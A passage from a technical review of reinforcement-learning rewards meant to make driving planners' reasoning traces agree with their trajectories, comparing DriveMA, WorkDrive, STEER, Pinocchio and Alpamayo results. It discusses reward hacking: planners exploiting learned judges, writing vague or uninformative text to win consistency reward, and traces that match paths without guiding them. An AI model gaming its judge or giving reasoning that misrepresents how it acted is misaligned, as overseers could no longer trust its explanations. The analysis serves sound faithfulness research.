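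This experiment used only correct declarations. It doesn't show whether the path would follow a declaration that conflicts with the images, or whether reinforcement learning made the path depend more on the declaration. Other researchers could test both because the trained 2-billion-parameter model is public. According to its Hugging Face model card, *DriveMA 2B*, the model is for research and has not been validated for safety-critical systems.

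### Why WorkDrive's model had fewer collisions

*WorkDrive* compares its model after SFT with the same model after reinforcement learning. The SFT version already wrote explanations and declarations. In the main results, both versions learned from labels that GPT-5.2 wrote with the help of separate vision models. Distances are in image pixels.

| Measure | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
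|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| Collision rate | 11.49% | 7.03% |
| ADE, first 5 waypoints | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| ADE, first 10 waypoints | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| ADE, all 15 waypoints | 11.01 | 10.68 |
| Error at the last waypoint | 38.35 | 35.87 |

The paths became slightly less accurate near the car and more accurate further ahead. With 2,032 validation samples, the collision rates correspond to about 233 and 143 collisions.

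The researchers repeated the comparison with three other sets of labels. The collision rate fell each time, from 10.74% to 7.82%, from 8.90% to 7.99%, and from 8.39% to 7.43%. A drop in all four comparisons is unlikely to be chance, though they share the same validation scenes. The main result looks unusually strong because its model had the highest collision rate after SFT. After reinforcement learning, all four models had rates between 7% and 8%.

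The slight loss of accuracy near the car was less consistent. It didn't occur with either set of labels from Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model, so it is probably not a general effect of the reward.

The drop in collisions is surprising because the reward doesn't penalize them. The most likely explanation is that the reward corrected the model's most common mismatch after SFT, in which it declared it would steer but planned a straight path. Roadworks often block the lane ahead, so a straight path may run into the cones. If the declaration was right, making the path follow it would move the car around them. This would also explain why accuracy improved mainly at later points on the path, where a small change in steering has had time to shift the car's position.

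But the reward would have been just as high if the model had kept its straight path and declared "Go straight". The explanation therefore holds only if training mostly changed the paths rather than the declarations. *WorkDrive* doesn't report how often each changed, which would be the most direct test.

Training might also have reduced collisions by making paths smoother, even if the text did not influence them. When waypoints jump from side to side, the path's average curvature is hard to predict, so it may often fail to match the declaration. A consistency reward would then favour smoother paths, which might hit fewer obstacles. A control run that rewarded smoothness and ignored the declaration would help separate this effect from the influence of the text.

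The model could also have avoided obstacles by planning shorter paths, since the reward doesn't check speed. This is less likely, because shorter paths would usually have increased the error at the last waypoint, which fell by 6.5%.

The dataset records positions in the camera image, not on the road, so a collision in these results probably means that the path overlaps an obstacle in the image. A path that passes safely behind a cone could also overlap it in the image, so the figures are not estimates of how often a car would crash.

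### When the model declares nothing

STEER's model uses its first token to choose between reasoning and giving a path directly. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs with reasoning rose from 50% to 64%. In testing, the model's answers averaged 315 tokens when it chose freely, 415 when the researchers forced it to reason, and 156 when they prevented it from reasoning. These averages suggest that it chose to reason in about 61% of test scenes, assuming that each type of answer is about as long when chosen freely as when forced.

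In the remaining scenes, a monitor receives eight waypoints and no declaration. It can still check the path against a map or detected obstacles, as it could with any planner. It can also compute a label from the path, but that label would always match the path it came from.

The monitor could get an explanation by forcing the model to reason. However, the model would then generate a new path along with the text, so the explanation might not fit the path the car was about to follow. Reasoning is also slow. On one NVIDIA H20 processor, an answer took 6.7 seconds with reasoning and 2.4 seconds without, for a path that covers only four seconds.

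The model also does not necessarily reason in the scenes where a monitor would most need the text. Training favours whichever option earns more reward, reasoning or not reasoning, without labels for a scene's difficulty or danger. When the researchers compared both options on the test scenes, the model had chosen the one with the higher driving score 81.1% of the time.

The consistency reward may itself influence this choice. If both routes have the same driving score P, and the declaration matches the path in a share c of cases, reasoning earns on average

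(0.8P + 0.1 + 0.1c) − (0.9P + 0.1) = 0.1(c − P)

more than a direct answer. When agreement is more common than good driving, the formula favours reasoning even if it doesn't improve the path. When mismatches are common, the model can gain by giving no explanation.

In testing, forced reasoning scored 90.8 out of 100 and forced direct answers scored 89.9. If every declaration matched its path, reasoning would earn 0.017 more total reward at these scores. Without the consistency term, and with the 0.9 weight on driving for both routes, it would earn 0.008 more. The consistency term could therefore account for about half of the incentive to reason. This is only an illustration, because *STEER* doesn't report how often declarations match paths. It also has no training run without the consistency term, so the term's effect on either agreement or driving is unknown.

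### What an uninformative declaration earns

Suppose a model declares that it will go straight on, and its path does so but hits a parked car. WorkDrive's reward gives this output 1, the highest possible score, so a path that steers around the car as declared can't score higher.

STEER's reward is much lower. Its model would have to declare a change of speed, such as "Accelerate" with "Lane Keep", and plan a matching path. If the simulator gave the crash a driving score of zero, the output would earn 0.2 for format and consistency. An output that avoided the car and had a driving score of 0.9 would earn 0.92.

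In DriveMA, the declaration "keep, straight" would earn the full consistency reward, but the path reward should be low. If the human driver had passed the parked car and the label recorded a left shift, the declaration would lose R_meta. If the driver had returned to the lane soon enough for the label to be "straight", the declaration would earn both R_meta and the consistency reward in full.

WorkDrive's model did not learn to drive straight everywhere, since that would probably have worsened its long-range accuracy. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to steer through roadworks, and made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate. With longer training, the reward would not stop the model from declaring "Go straight" more often, as long as its paths also became straighter.

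## Learned judges and rewards based on the model's own probabilities

A rule can compare a declared manoeuvre with a path, but it can't check whether a free-text explanation supports the manoeuvre. Developers have tried two other kinds of reward for this. One uses a learned judge, a neural network that scores the trace. The other measures how much the trace raises the probability that the driving model assigns to a path. Foutter and colleagues compared the two kinds in July 2026 by training the same planner with five rewards.

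### Five links in one output

The planner writes three pieces of text, followed by 24 waypoints that cover six seconds. For the parked car, the text might be:

- Description: "A two-way street with a car parked on the right, partly in our lane."
- Justification: "The parked car blocks part of our lane and no traffic is coming, so we can move around it at our current speed."
- Meta-action: "set speed tracking, out-of-lane nudge left."

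The judge, which Foutter and colleagues named Pinocchio, checks five links:

1. Scene to description: the camera image shows what the description claims.
2. Description to justification: the described scene supports the reasons given.
3. Justification to meta-action: the reasons lead to the declared manoeuvre.
4. Meta-action to trajectory: the path carries out the declared manoeuvre.
5. Justification to trajectory: the path does what the justification describes.

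If the path goes straight and stops behind the parked car, links 4 and 5 fail. Link 5 can also fail when link 4 passes, because meta-actions are coarse. For example, "yield" covers both slowing and stopping. If the justification describes a stop to let a pedestrian cross but the path only slows down, link 4 passes and link 5 fails.

### How Gemini labelled the training data

To train Pinocchio, the researchers collected 40,000 records in four equal groups. The first group contained traces that Google's Gemini wrote for recorded drives, and the second contained the planner's outputs after SFT. For the third, a program replaced one part of each record with the same part of another record. For the fourth, Gemini rewrote one part of each record to introduce a contradiction that a keyword search would miss.

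Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the links in every record as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, a top-down plot of the path and a speed chart. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to reproduce these labels.

Four people also labelled 100 of the records. The table compares their labels with Gemini's. It also compares Pinocchio's verdicts with Gemini's labels on 250 held-out annotations. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples, so guessing scores 0.5.

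| Link | Gemini matches the human majority | Mean kappa between two people | Mean kappa between Gemini and one person | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scene to description | 78 of 90 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.81 |
| 2. Description to justification | 79 of 91 | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.78 |
| 3. Justification to meta-action | 90 of 95 | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| 4. Meta-action to trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.88 |
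| 5. Justification to trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

Gemini matched the majority on 87% to 95% of examples, but these figures exclude two-two ties, which are probably the hardest cases. On links 3 to 5, Gemini agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The evidence for the first two links is weaker. On link 1, one annotator barely agreed with the other three, which lowers the human average. Those three agreed with each other at kappas of 0.64 to 0.73, while Gemini agreed with them at 0.55 to 0.59. On link 2, Gemini agreed with individual people less than they agreed with each other. Foutter and colleagues defend these labels by noting that Gemini's kappa with the majority, 0.523, is almost the same as the average kappa between two people. But a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so agreeing with it is usually easier than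 agreeing with one person.

Another problem with link 2 is that the paper defines it as a check of the justification against the description, but Gemini was instructed to ignore the description and use the camera image when labelling it. In some records, Gemini had rewritten the description so that it would no longer support the justification. Under the labelling instructions, such a record would fail link 1 but could still pass link 2. This may be one reason Pinocchio is least accurate on link 2.

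Pinocchio's overall balanced accuracy of 0.87 measures its agreement with Gemini, so its agreement with people is probably lower. As a rough example for link 2, suppose Pinocchio matches Gemini 78% of the time, Gemini matches the human majority 87% of the time, and their errors are independent. Pinocchio would then match the human majority about 71% of the time.

### Turning five verdicts into a reward

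For each link e, Pinocchio produces one score for the verdict "consistent", l⁺, and another for "inconsistent", l⁻. These give a probability:

P_e = exp(l⁺) / (exp(l⁺) + exp(l⁻))

The consistency reward is the sum of the logarithms over the five links:

r_faith = Σ log P_e

The full reward adds two terms with equal weight:

r = −ADE + r_faith + r_format

Here r_format is +1 for a correctly structured output and −10 otherwise.

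Because of the logarithm, the reward depends most on the least probable link. Raising a link's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.1. The terms have equal weight, so bringing the path 2.3 metres closer to the human driver's would also add 2.3.

Suppose the human driver passed the parked car. Pinocchio gives every sound link a probability of 0.95 and every broken link 0.05. A path that passes the car has an ADE of 1 metre, and a path that stops has an ADE of about 12 metres over this planner's six seconds.

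| Trace describes | Path | −ADE | r_faith | Total with format | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Passes | −1 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +8.4 |
| Stopping | Stops | −12 | −0.26 | −11.26 | −2.6 |
| Passing | Stops | −12 | −6.15 | −17.15 | −8.4 |
| Stopping | Passes | −1 | −6.15 | −6.15 | +2.6 |

The last rollout contradicts itself but still gets a positive advantage because its path is close to the human driver's. The consistent rollout that stops gets a negative advantage. In this example, ADE largely determines which path the training favours, and Pinocchio determines which text goes with that path.

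Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes, with 16 rollouts per scene. Pinocchio judges each link separately, so each group of 16 rollouts needs 80 verdicts.

### The four rival rewards

The other four runs started from the same SFT model and used the same training settings. The simplest reward was −ADE alone.

The second came from a reference judge, an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. Like the grader in *Alpamayo-R1*, it graded the planner's trace against the recorded one. It also received both paths, so the path could influence the grade. Gemini generated the recorded traces.

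The third, ADE-Reason, adapts a method for text models. In *RLPR* (2025), reasoning earns a reward based on the probability that the model then assigns to the correct answer. ADE-Reason uses the model's own path instead of a correct one:

1. The planner generates a trace z and a trajectory a from the images o.
2. A program computes log p(a | z, o), the log-probability of that trajectory with the trace present.
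3. It removes the trace and computes log p(a | o) for the same trajectory.
4. The reward is tanh(10 · [log p(a | z, o) − log p(a | o)]).

The tanh function limits the reward to between −1 and 1. If we average the difference in brackets, before applying tanh, over the trajectories that the planner would generate after trace z, we get the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory probabilities with and without the trace. This is zero if the trace doesn't affect the probabilities and positive if it does, so ADE-Reason aims to make the planner's trajectories depend on the trace.

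But the trajectory can depend on the trace and still contradict it. A planner that wrote "stop behind the parked car" and then always passed the car could earn nearly the full reward if it was less likely to pass without the text. Removing the trace also gives the planner a kind of input that wasn't in its SFT data, so almost any text might raise the path's probability by making the input more like that data.

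The factor of 10 also makes the reward nearly the same for slightly useful and very useful traces. A trace that makes the whole 24-waypoint path only 35% more probable already receives 0.995.

The fourth reward, ADE-Swap, replaces the trace instead of removing it:

1. The planner generates a trace and a trajectory.
2. A program draws five replacement traces from a store of earlier outputs, each with a different meta-action.
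3. It computes the average probability per waypoint (a geometric mean) of the original trajectory after its own trace, and again after each replacement.
4. The reward is tanh(10 · [p_own − p_swapped]), where p_swapped is the mean over the five replacements.

Suppose the planner passes the parked car, and this path has an average probability of 0.60 after its own trace and 0.45 after traces that imply stopping or turning. The reward is tanh(1.5), or about 0.91. If replacing the trace made no difference, the reward would be 0.

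This is a better test of dependence because a trace is always present. However, the replacement justifications come from other scenes, so one might mention a roundabout that isn't there. The path could then become less probable because the text is out of place, even if the planner ignores the manoeuvre it describes.

### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on drives in the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini judged the five links. The "all links" column gives the percentage of outputs that were consistent overall.

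| Training | ADE | All links | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.117 m | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| ADE only | 4.169 m | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reference judge | 4.282 m | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| ADE-Reason | 5.546 m | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| ADE-Swap | 4.196 m | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
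| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

Training on ADE alone raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, although that reward does not compare the text with the path. Most of the gain came on links 4 and 5. The SFT planner's paths were poor, and a badly wrong path often fails to carry out the manoeuvre in the text. When the paths improved, more of them matched text that was already reasonable.

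DriveMA showed the opposite effect, but its declarations already matched the path in 91% of cases after SFT, so there were few mismatches for better paths to fix. The effect of a path reward on consistency therefore seems to depend on what was wrong with the model beforehand. Because a path reward alone can raise consistency, a gain over SFT can't be attributed entirely to a consistency reward. Pinocchio's gain is 34 points over SFT but 18 over the ADE-only run.

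The reference judge achieved most of that gain without training on consistency labels. It did better than Pinocchio on links 1 and 2, probably because it has a recorded description to compare with. Foutter and colleagues point out that Pinocchio is also least accurate on these two links, which suggests that the critic's errors weakened its reward. Pinocchio did better on links 4 and 5, where the path has to match the text.

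Its overall lead over the reference judge was 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 points on about 15,000 held-out US scenes (64.8% against 62.4%). These samples are large, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the gap. But the researchers judged consistency in only one of three trials, so it's unclear how much these figures vary between trials. Pinocchio's paths were also slightly further from the human driver's than those from ADE-only training, by about 16 centimetres in Germany and 11 in the US.

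The planner was less consistent after training with ADE-Reason than after SFT. Consistency fell most on link 4, from 60.1% to 51.6%. This fits the weakness in ADE-Reason's formula, which rewards text for making a path more probable without checking that the text describes that path. The planner could have learned to use its trace as a signal for a path that the words don't describe, but the published tests don't show whether it did.

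ADE-Swap and ADE-only training gave almost the same results. ADE-Swap may still have worked, because it aims to make the path depend on the trace, and Gemini scored only whether the outputs fit together. A fair test would replace both planners' traces and compare how far their paths move, but the paper doesn't report one.

It is also unclear exactly what ADE-Swap rewarded. The published formula does not include the human path, yet the run's ADE fell from 6.117 to 4.196 metres. The run probably also included the −ADE term, as the name suggests. If so, differences of several metres in ADE could easily have outweighed a dependence reward that never exceeds 1.

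### A student test of a simpler reward

Another way to reward useful reasoning is to measure whether it brings the path closer to the human driver's. This idea comes from student work, Wang's *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a report for a Stanford course. Wang is also a co-author of the Pinocchio paper. The reasoning-delta reward is

r = ADE_without − ADE_with

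where ADE_with is the error of a rollout that includes a trace, and ADE_without is the error when the planner skips the trace. The reward is positive if reasoning helped.

The reasoning-delta reward made no measurable difference compared with rewarding −ADE directly. On 2,000 US scenes, the average error was 6.33 metres after SFT, 6.08 with the direct reward and 6.10 with the reasoning-delta reward, with standard errors of about 0.10 metres. On 2,000 German scenes, the two rewards gave 9.29 and 9.23 metres.

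Wang offers two main explanations. The first is that training lasted only 500 steps, about a ninth of one pass through the data, and hardly changed the planner. The second is that the trace had almost no effect on accuracy to begin with. In 336 scenes where the planner produced a complete path both with and without a trace, the error was 6.840 metres with it and 6.841 metres without it. The trace made up about 5% of the text and image tokens in the planner's context, and SFT had taught the planner to use it for naming manoeuvres, not for working out waypoints.

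An earlier comparison was biased against reasoning. It found a path error of 6.33 metres with reasoning and 4.31 without, but without a reasoning trace the planner often stopped before the last waypoint. The program scored only the waypoints the planner produced, and those near the car are the easiest to predict. Wang suspects that the same flaw affected the baseline used in the reward.

There is also a simpler explanation for the tie. Wang calculated the error without a trace once per image and reused it, so it was normally the same for all rollouts in a group. If we call this shared value B, the advantage of rollout i is

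(B − ADEᵢ) − (B − mean ADE) = mean ADE − ADEᵢ

B cancels out, leaving the same advantage as −ADE. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Wang did, doesn't change this. Apart from random variation and any refresh of the baseline within a group, the two runs had the same training signal, so they would probably have tied even with a planner that relied heavily on its text.

ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap avoid this problem because each rollout has its own trajectory, so the quantity they subtract differs between rollouts.

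Wang also tried two rewards closer to *RLPR*, based on the probability of the human driver's path. That idea is hard to apply to driving because the planner writes coordinates one digit at a time. Positions of 3.99 and 4.00 metres are a centimetre apart but have no digits in common, so the probability of the exact text is a poor measure of distance.

One version therefore used a small added network to estimate the path's probability. Wang had trained this network on the planner's internal states without traces, and the network's path error rose from 6.5 to 31 metres when it was applied to states with traces, which made the reward useless. The other version measured the probability of landing within 10 centimetres of each human waypoint, a tolerance that proved too strict. Neither version beat SFT on the US scenes, and Wang concludes that the experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea.

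Probabilities can also help before reinforcement learning, when developers choose which traces to imitate. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, generate several candidate traces for each recorded action a* and give each one a weight:

w(z) = p(a* | z, o) · p(z | o) / q(z | o, a*)

The first factor is large when the trace makes the human's action more probable. The remaining ratio compares how likely the model is to write the trace without and with the action as input, which lowers the weight of traces it is likely to write only when given the action. The method then samples one trace according to these weights and retrains the model on it.

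In driving, this reduced a collision measure by 21% compared with training on all available types of reasoning. Traces get higher weights when they help predict what the human did, but the weights don't measure whether the retrained model's own path matches its text.

### When the judge is wrong

In the Pinocchio experiment, Gemini wrote the reference traces, altered some of the critic's training records, labelled all of those records and graded the final planners. Pinocchio is in effect a small copy of the grader, so part of its 61.4% may reflect how well the planner learned Gemini's preferences.

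This kind of overlap can inflate scores. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on answers written by larger ones, then had the larger models judge the small models' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each favoured the models trained on their own answers. The bias was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so its size depends on the models involved. The Pinocchio planner learned from Gemini's verdicts as well as its writing, so the verdicts could also introduce bias.

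The reference judge also used traces written by Gemini but wasn't trained on Gemini's verdicts, so Pinocchio's small lead over that judge is the result most likely to shrink under a different grader. The 18-point lead over ADE-only training is harder to attribute to bias alone.

Researchers could check this without retraining anything. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which Llama 3.3 both guided the choice of prompts and graded the results. The researchers had judges from other model families regrade the saved outputs, and their method kept its lead under every judge. Foutter and colleagues report no such check for the German results.

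Human agreement with Gemini on 100 traces only partly answers the concern, because those traces came from the critic's dataset. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring outputs, including those the critic wrongly accepts, so mistakes that are rare in an ordinary sample can become common. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge mathematics without special training. A penalty for moving away from the SFT model might have limited such exploitation, but the Pinocchio runs had none. Gemini's final grading could expose mistakes that only Pinocchio makes, but not mistakes that the two share.

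The planner could raise its score by writing less specific text, and the paper doesn't measure whether it did. Under Gemini's labelling instructions, a justification passes link 5 if it makes no specific claim about the car's movement, so "Proceed with care around the parked car" could pass with almost any path. Alpamayo's rule, by contrast, gives 0 to a trace with no recognizable manoeuvre.

Fixed rules avoid some of these problems, but they can inflate a planner's score when they are also used to evaluate it. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model judge with hand-written rules as rewards for a planner that outputs meta-actions but no path. Consistency rose from 62.15% after SFT to 90.65% with the judge and 97.20% with the rules. The consistency score was computed with the same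 rules, so the rule-trained planner had been trained directly on its test. However, it also chose the correct manoeuvre more often than the judge-trained planner (80.14% of scenes against 77.18%), a measure that doesn't use the rules.

Two people checked the rules on 585 outputs from the systems that generate training labels, and their verdicts matched 96.2% of the time. Most outputs were consistent, which makes a high match rate easier to reach by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73. On unusual scenes, such as snow or complicated traffic signs, the planner's average consistency score fell to 85.18%.

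Hand-written rules can also flag a sensible plan as a contradiction. One of Yang and colleagues' rules requires the car to slow down or stop whenever the trace lists an immediate obstacle in its path. If the parked car counts as such an obstacle, a trace that describes passing it at a steady speed fails the check, even when the road is clear and the car drives as described.

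## Why agreement does not show that the text guides the trajectory

A consistency reward R(z, a) depends only on whether the trace z and the trajectory a match, not on how the network arrived at them. Training can therefore raise it in four ways:

- The trajectory changes to follow the text. The trace describes passing the parked car, and a path that used to stop now passes.
- The text changes to describe the trajectory. The path was going to stop anyway, and the trace now describes stopping.
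- The network works out each output separately from the images, and the two coincide more often.
- Both outputs retreat to a common manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane at a steady speed, which is easy to describe and to carry out almost anywhere.

The text guides the path only if the network uses the text to plan it. But a trace can also describe a path the network hasn't planned yet, because the network already has the images when it writes the trace. If the images largely determine the path, the network can learn to predict from them what it will do.

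Ordinary GRPO doesn't favour correcting the path over correcting the text. For each rollout, the update is roughly proportional to

A · [∇ log p(z | o) + ∇ log p(a | z, o)]

where ∇ is the change in the network's weights that most increases the probability. The same advantage A multiplies both terms, so a mismatch makes both the trace and the path less likely.

Agreement can also rise substantially when neither output affects the other. In the earlier example of a network that learned each output separately, the trace describes passing the parked car in 70% of samples, the path independently passes it in 70%, and the two agree in 58%. A trace that describes passing is rewarded 70% of the time and one that describes waiting is rewarded 30% of the time, so training favours passing. The same holds for the path. As both probabilities of passing rise to 99%, agreement rises to 98%, even though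 the text still has no effect on the path.

How researchers generate outputs for testing can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Even before any consistency training, the network in this example would normally describe passing and then pass under greedy decoding, giving 100% agreement.

Zheng and colleagues' training method for DriveMA makes it harder to fix a mismatch by changing the text, because the consistency reward is applied only to the path's tokens. But the model can still learn to produce paths that match the declarations without using them. The method samples a group of eight outputs per scene. If the model makes its most common declaration for a scene 95% of the time, all eight declarations are the same in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). In those groups, a path based on the images alone can match every declaration,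 so the reward does not favour using the text. The separate reward for correct declarations probably makes such groups more common, because it pushes the declarations towards one answer per scene.

### Two planners with the same score

Suppose a parked car blocks the lane in half of all scenes and the lane is clear in the rest. A text-guided planner writes a trace from the images and then plans its path from the trace. An image-guided planner writes the same trace but plans its path from the images.

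| | Text-guided planner | Image-guided planner |
|---|---|---|
| Lane blocked | "Nudge left"; path nudges left | "Nudge left"; path nudges left |
| Lane clear | "Keep lane"; path keeps the lane | "Keep lane"; path keeps the lane |
| Agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Paths that change when a researcher swaps the two traces | 100% | 0% |

For every scene, the two planners have the same joint distribution over text and trajectory, p(z, a | o), so no score based only on the images and the planner's outputs can distinguish them. This holds whether the score comes from a rule, a learned judge or a careful person. A better judge would catch more contradictions between text and trajectory, but neither planner produces any.

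They differ only in p(a | z, o) for traces that they never write in the given scene, such as "Keep lane" when the lane is blocked. GRPO samples the planner's own outputs, so an ordinary consistency reward never scores a trajectory paired with one of these traces. ADE-Swap tests other traces by replacing the text and recalculating the path's probability.

A real network may fall between these two cases. If the trace determined the path in 30% of scenes and the images determined it in the rest, agreement would still be 100%, but swapping the traces would change only 30% of the paths. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that current driving models are close to the image-guided case, with reasoning produced "in parallel with, rather than upstream of" the trajectory.

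Agreement is more informative when the same images lead to different traces. Suppose a planner's trace describes passing in 70 of 100 samples for one scene and waiting in the other 30. A path that ignores the trace can match it in at most about 70 samples, by always passing. If the path matches in all 100, it must depend on something in the trace, because the images are the same and the traces are sampled at random.

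The published scores omit this information. *Alpamayo-R1* scores only the most likely of six rollouts for each scene, and Zheng and colleagues use greedy decoding, which produces one output per scene.

### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A planner is mechanistically faithful if the steps in its reasoning trace produce the path. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, and assessing it requires only the outputs.

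With z₁ for the scene description, z₂ for the justification and z₃ for the meta-action, they model an ideal planner as a chain:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The images o appear only in the first factor. After that, each step depends only on the one before it.

The definition of mechanistic faithfulness uses an intervention, written do(zₖ = z′), which means overwriting step k with z′ regardless of what the planner would have written. For a trace with K steps, the planner is mechanistically faithful if

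p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z_K)]

where E averages over the later steps that the planner writes after z′. Neither the images nor the earlier steps appear on the right-hand side, so once z′ is in place they make no further difference. In Foutter and colleagues' example, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, even though the images originally led the planner to keep its lane.

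Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the chain is a strong assumption. Taken literally, it rules out competent driving. For example, a planner might declare "out-of-lane nudge left" for a parked car 20 metres ahead and for another 50 metres ahead. If the path depended only on that label, the planner could not time the two swerves differently. Alpamayo's decoder violates the assumption by design because it receives information from the images as well as the trace. A more practical definition would let the trace determine the manoeuvre and the images determine its timing and distance.

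Because mechanistic faithfulness is hard to train for directly, Foutter and colleagues substitute trace consistency:

F = ∏ R(u, v)

The product covers the five links that Pinocchio checks. R(u, v) is 1 if the parts u and v are consistent and 0 otherwise, so one inconsistent link makes F zero.

Their proposition is that if a planner is mechanistically faithful and R makes no mistakes, every output has F = 1. The proof sketch has three steps:

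1. For neighbouring parts, such as the meta-action and the path, the planner generates the later part from the earlier one. The later part therefore carries out the earlier one's meaning, and R is 1.
2. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification can influence the path only through the meta-action. Everything relevant in the path therefore traces back to the justification, and R is again 1.
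3. All five factors are 1, so their product is 1.

The argument does not follow from the intervention equation alone. A planner that always swerves right after writing "nudge left" and left after writing "nudge right" can satisfy the equation, because its path depends entirely on the meta-action. Yet its path and meta-action never agree when it nudges. The proof sketch excludes this planner only by assuming that each step carries out the meaning of the step before.

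The path can also fail to match the justification even when the planner follows its chain perfectly. If the justification describes stopping for a pedestrian and the meta-action is "yield", a path based only on the meta-action might slow down without stopping, and so fail the check. Foutter and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each step keeps all the relevant information from earlier steps, but a short list of manoeuvres cannot hold all that information.

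If we grant these assumptions, a contradiction shows that a planner is not mechanistically faithful, but consistency still doesn't show that it is. The image-guided planner can write a true description, a sound justification and a matching meta-action, so that F is 1 in every scene, while its path depends on none of them. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this after the proof and in their list of limitations, yet their abstract presents an 18% improvement in consistency over training on trajectory error as an improvement in "faithfulness".

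### When changing the text costs reward

The best reply to this argument is that developers often combine the consistency reward with another reward that discourages changing the text. For example, Alpamayo's training grades each trace against a reference trace. Suppose the human driver passed the parked car, and a rollout's trace describes passing but its path stops. As in the earlier example, the grader gives 5 to a trace that describes passing and 1 to a trace that describes stopping, and training adds the rewards. Changing the trace to "Stop behind the parked car" would gain 1 point for consistency but lose 4 on the grade, while changing the path would gain the same point without losing any.

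Alpamayo's results fit this reply. Adding the consistency reward brought the paths closer to the human driver's without lowering the reasoning grade. If training had mainly changed the text to describe the old paths, the grade would probably have fallen and the paths would have stayed about where they were. If the model had retreated to one common manoeuvre, the grade would probably have fallen too. So training most likely changed the paths.

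The reply doesn't apply to every consistency reward. WorkDrive's reward has no term for the correct declaration, so its model can change the declaration without losing reward. In the Pinocchio experiment, the term for trajectory error keeps the path close to the human driver's, but no term compares the trace with a recorded one. Pinocchio does penalize false descriptions and weak justifications, but where several manoeuvres are reasonable, changing the text often loses less reward than changing the path. Compared with training on trajectory error alone, Pinocchio improved consistency but made the paths slightly less accurate, so much of the improvement probably came from changes to the text.

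### One recorded drive behind both outputs

Even in Alpamayo's case, a path that changed to match the text may not depend on it. NVIDIA's labelling model is given the human driver's path before it writes the reference trace for the same recorded drive. If the driver passed a parked car, the trace describes passing, even if waiting was equally reasonable. DriveMA's labels also come from the human driver's path.

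The reference traces in the Pinocchio experiment have the same origin. Gemini received a camera image with the recorded path drawn on it in red, a top-down plot of the path and a speed chart. It was instructed to explain the driving as a response to the scene and objective, without mentioning the path or the charts. The planner therefore learned from explanations that were generated with the recorded path as an input.

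Training can pull the reasoning trace and the path towards the same manoeuvre. Suppose there are two possible manoeuvres, and the trace and the path each match the human driver's choice 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 68% of scenes, because both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. If training raises each one's accuracy to 95% and their errors stay independent, agreement rises to 90.5% without any link between them.

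In the Alpamayo run that combined the reasoning and consistency rewards, the rewards influenced the path indirectly, through the reasoning trace. During training, the network could learn through the text which path to plan from the images, and then no longer need the text.

Foutter and colleagues found that improving path accuracy alone can raise agreement, on both US and German roads. On the held-out US scenes, training only on trajectory error raised overall consistency from 31.8% to 47.4%.

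They also used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo 1.5 with its version from before reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two models' reasoning traces differed and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which model's path was closer to the human driver's. After reinforcement learning, sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the new trace, as we would expect if the path followed the text. But the new model's path was also often closer where the trace was unchanged or worse. Where the trace was unchanged, the new model might have followed the same text more closely, but that explanation is less plausible where the trace was worse. The evidence is weak because the researchers divided only 200 samples among several categories.

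Measuring how often the path matches wrong traces would be a better test. If the path follows the text, it should often repeat the trace's mistakes. If the network instead predicts the human's manoeuvre separately in each output, matches should be much rarer, only 5% of wrong traces in the example with 95% accuracy. A high match rate would still not settle the question, because the network might miss the parked car and make the same mistake in both outputs. The ablation tables in *Alpamayo-R1* and in Zheng and colleagues' paper give only averages, so they don't show this rate.

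Good scores for the text and the trajectory separately also don't show that the text guides the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues point out that a model can score well on both even if its trajectory doesn't depend on its reasoning.

### When the training reward is also the test

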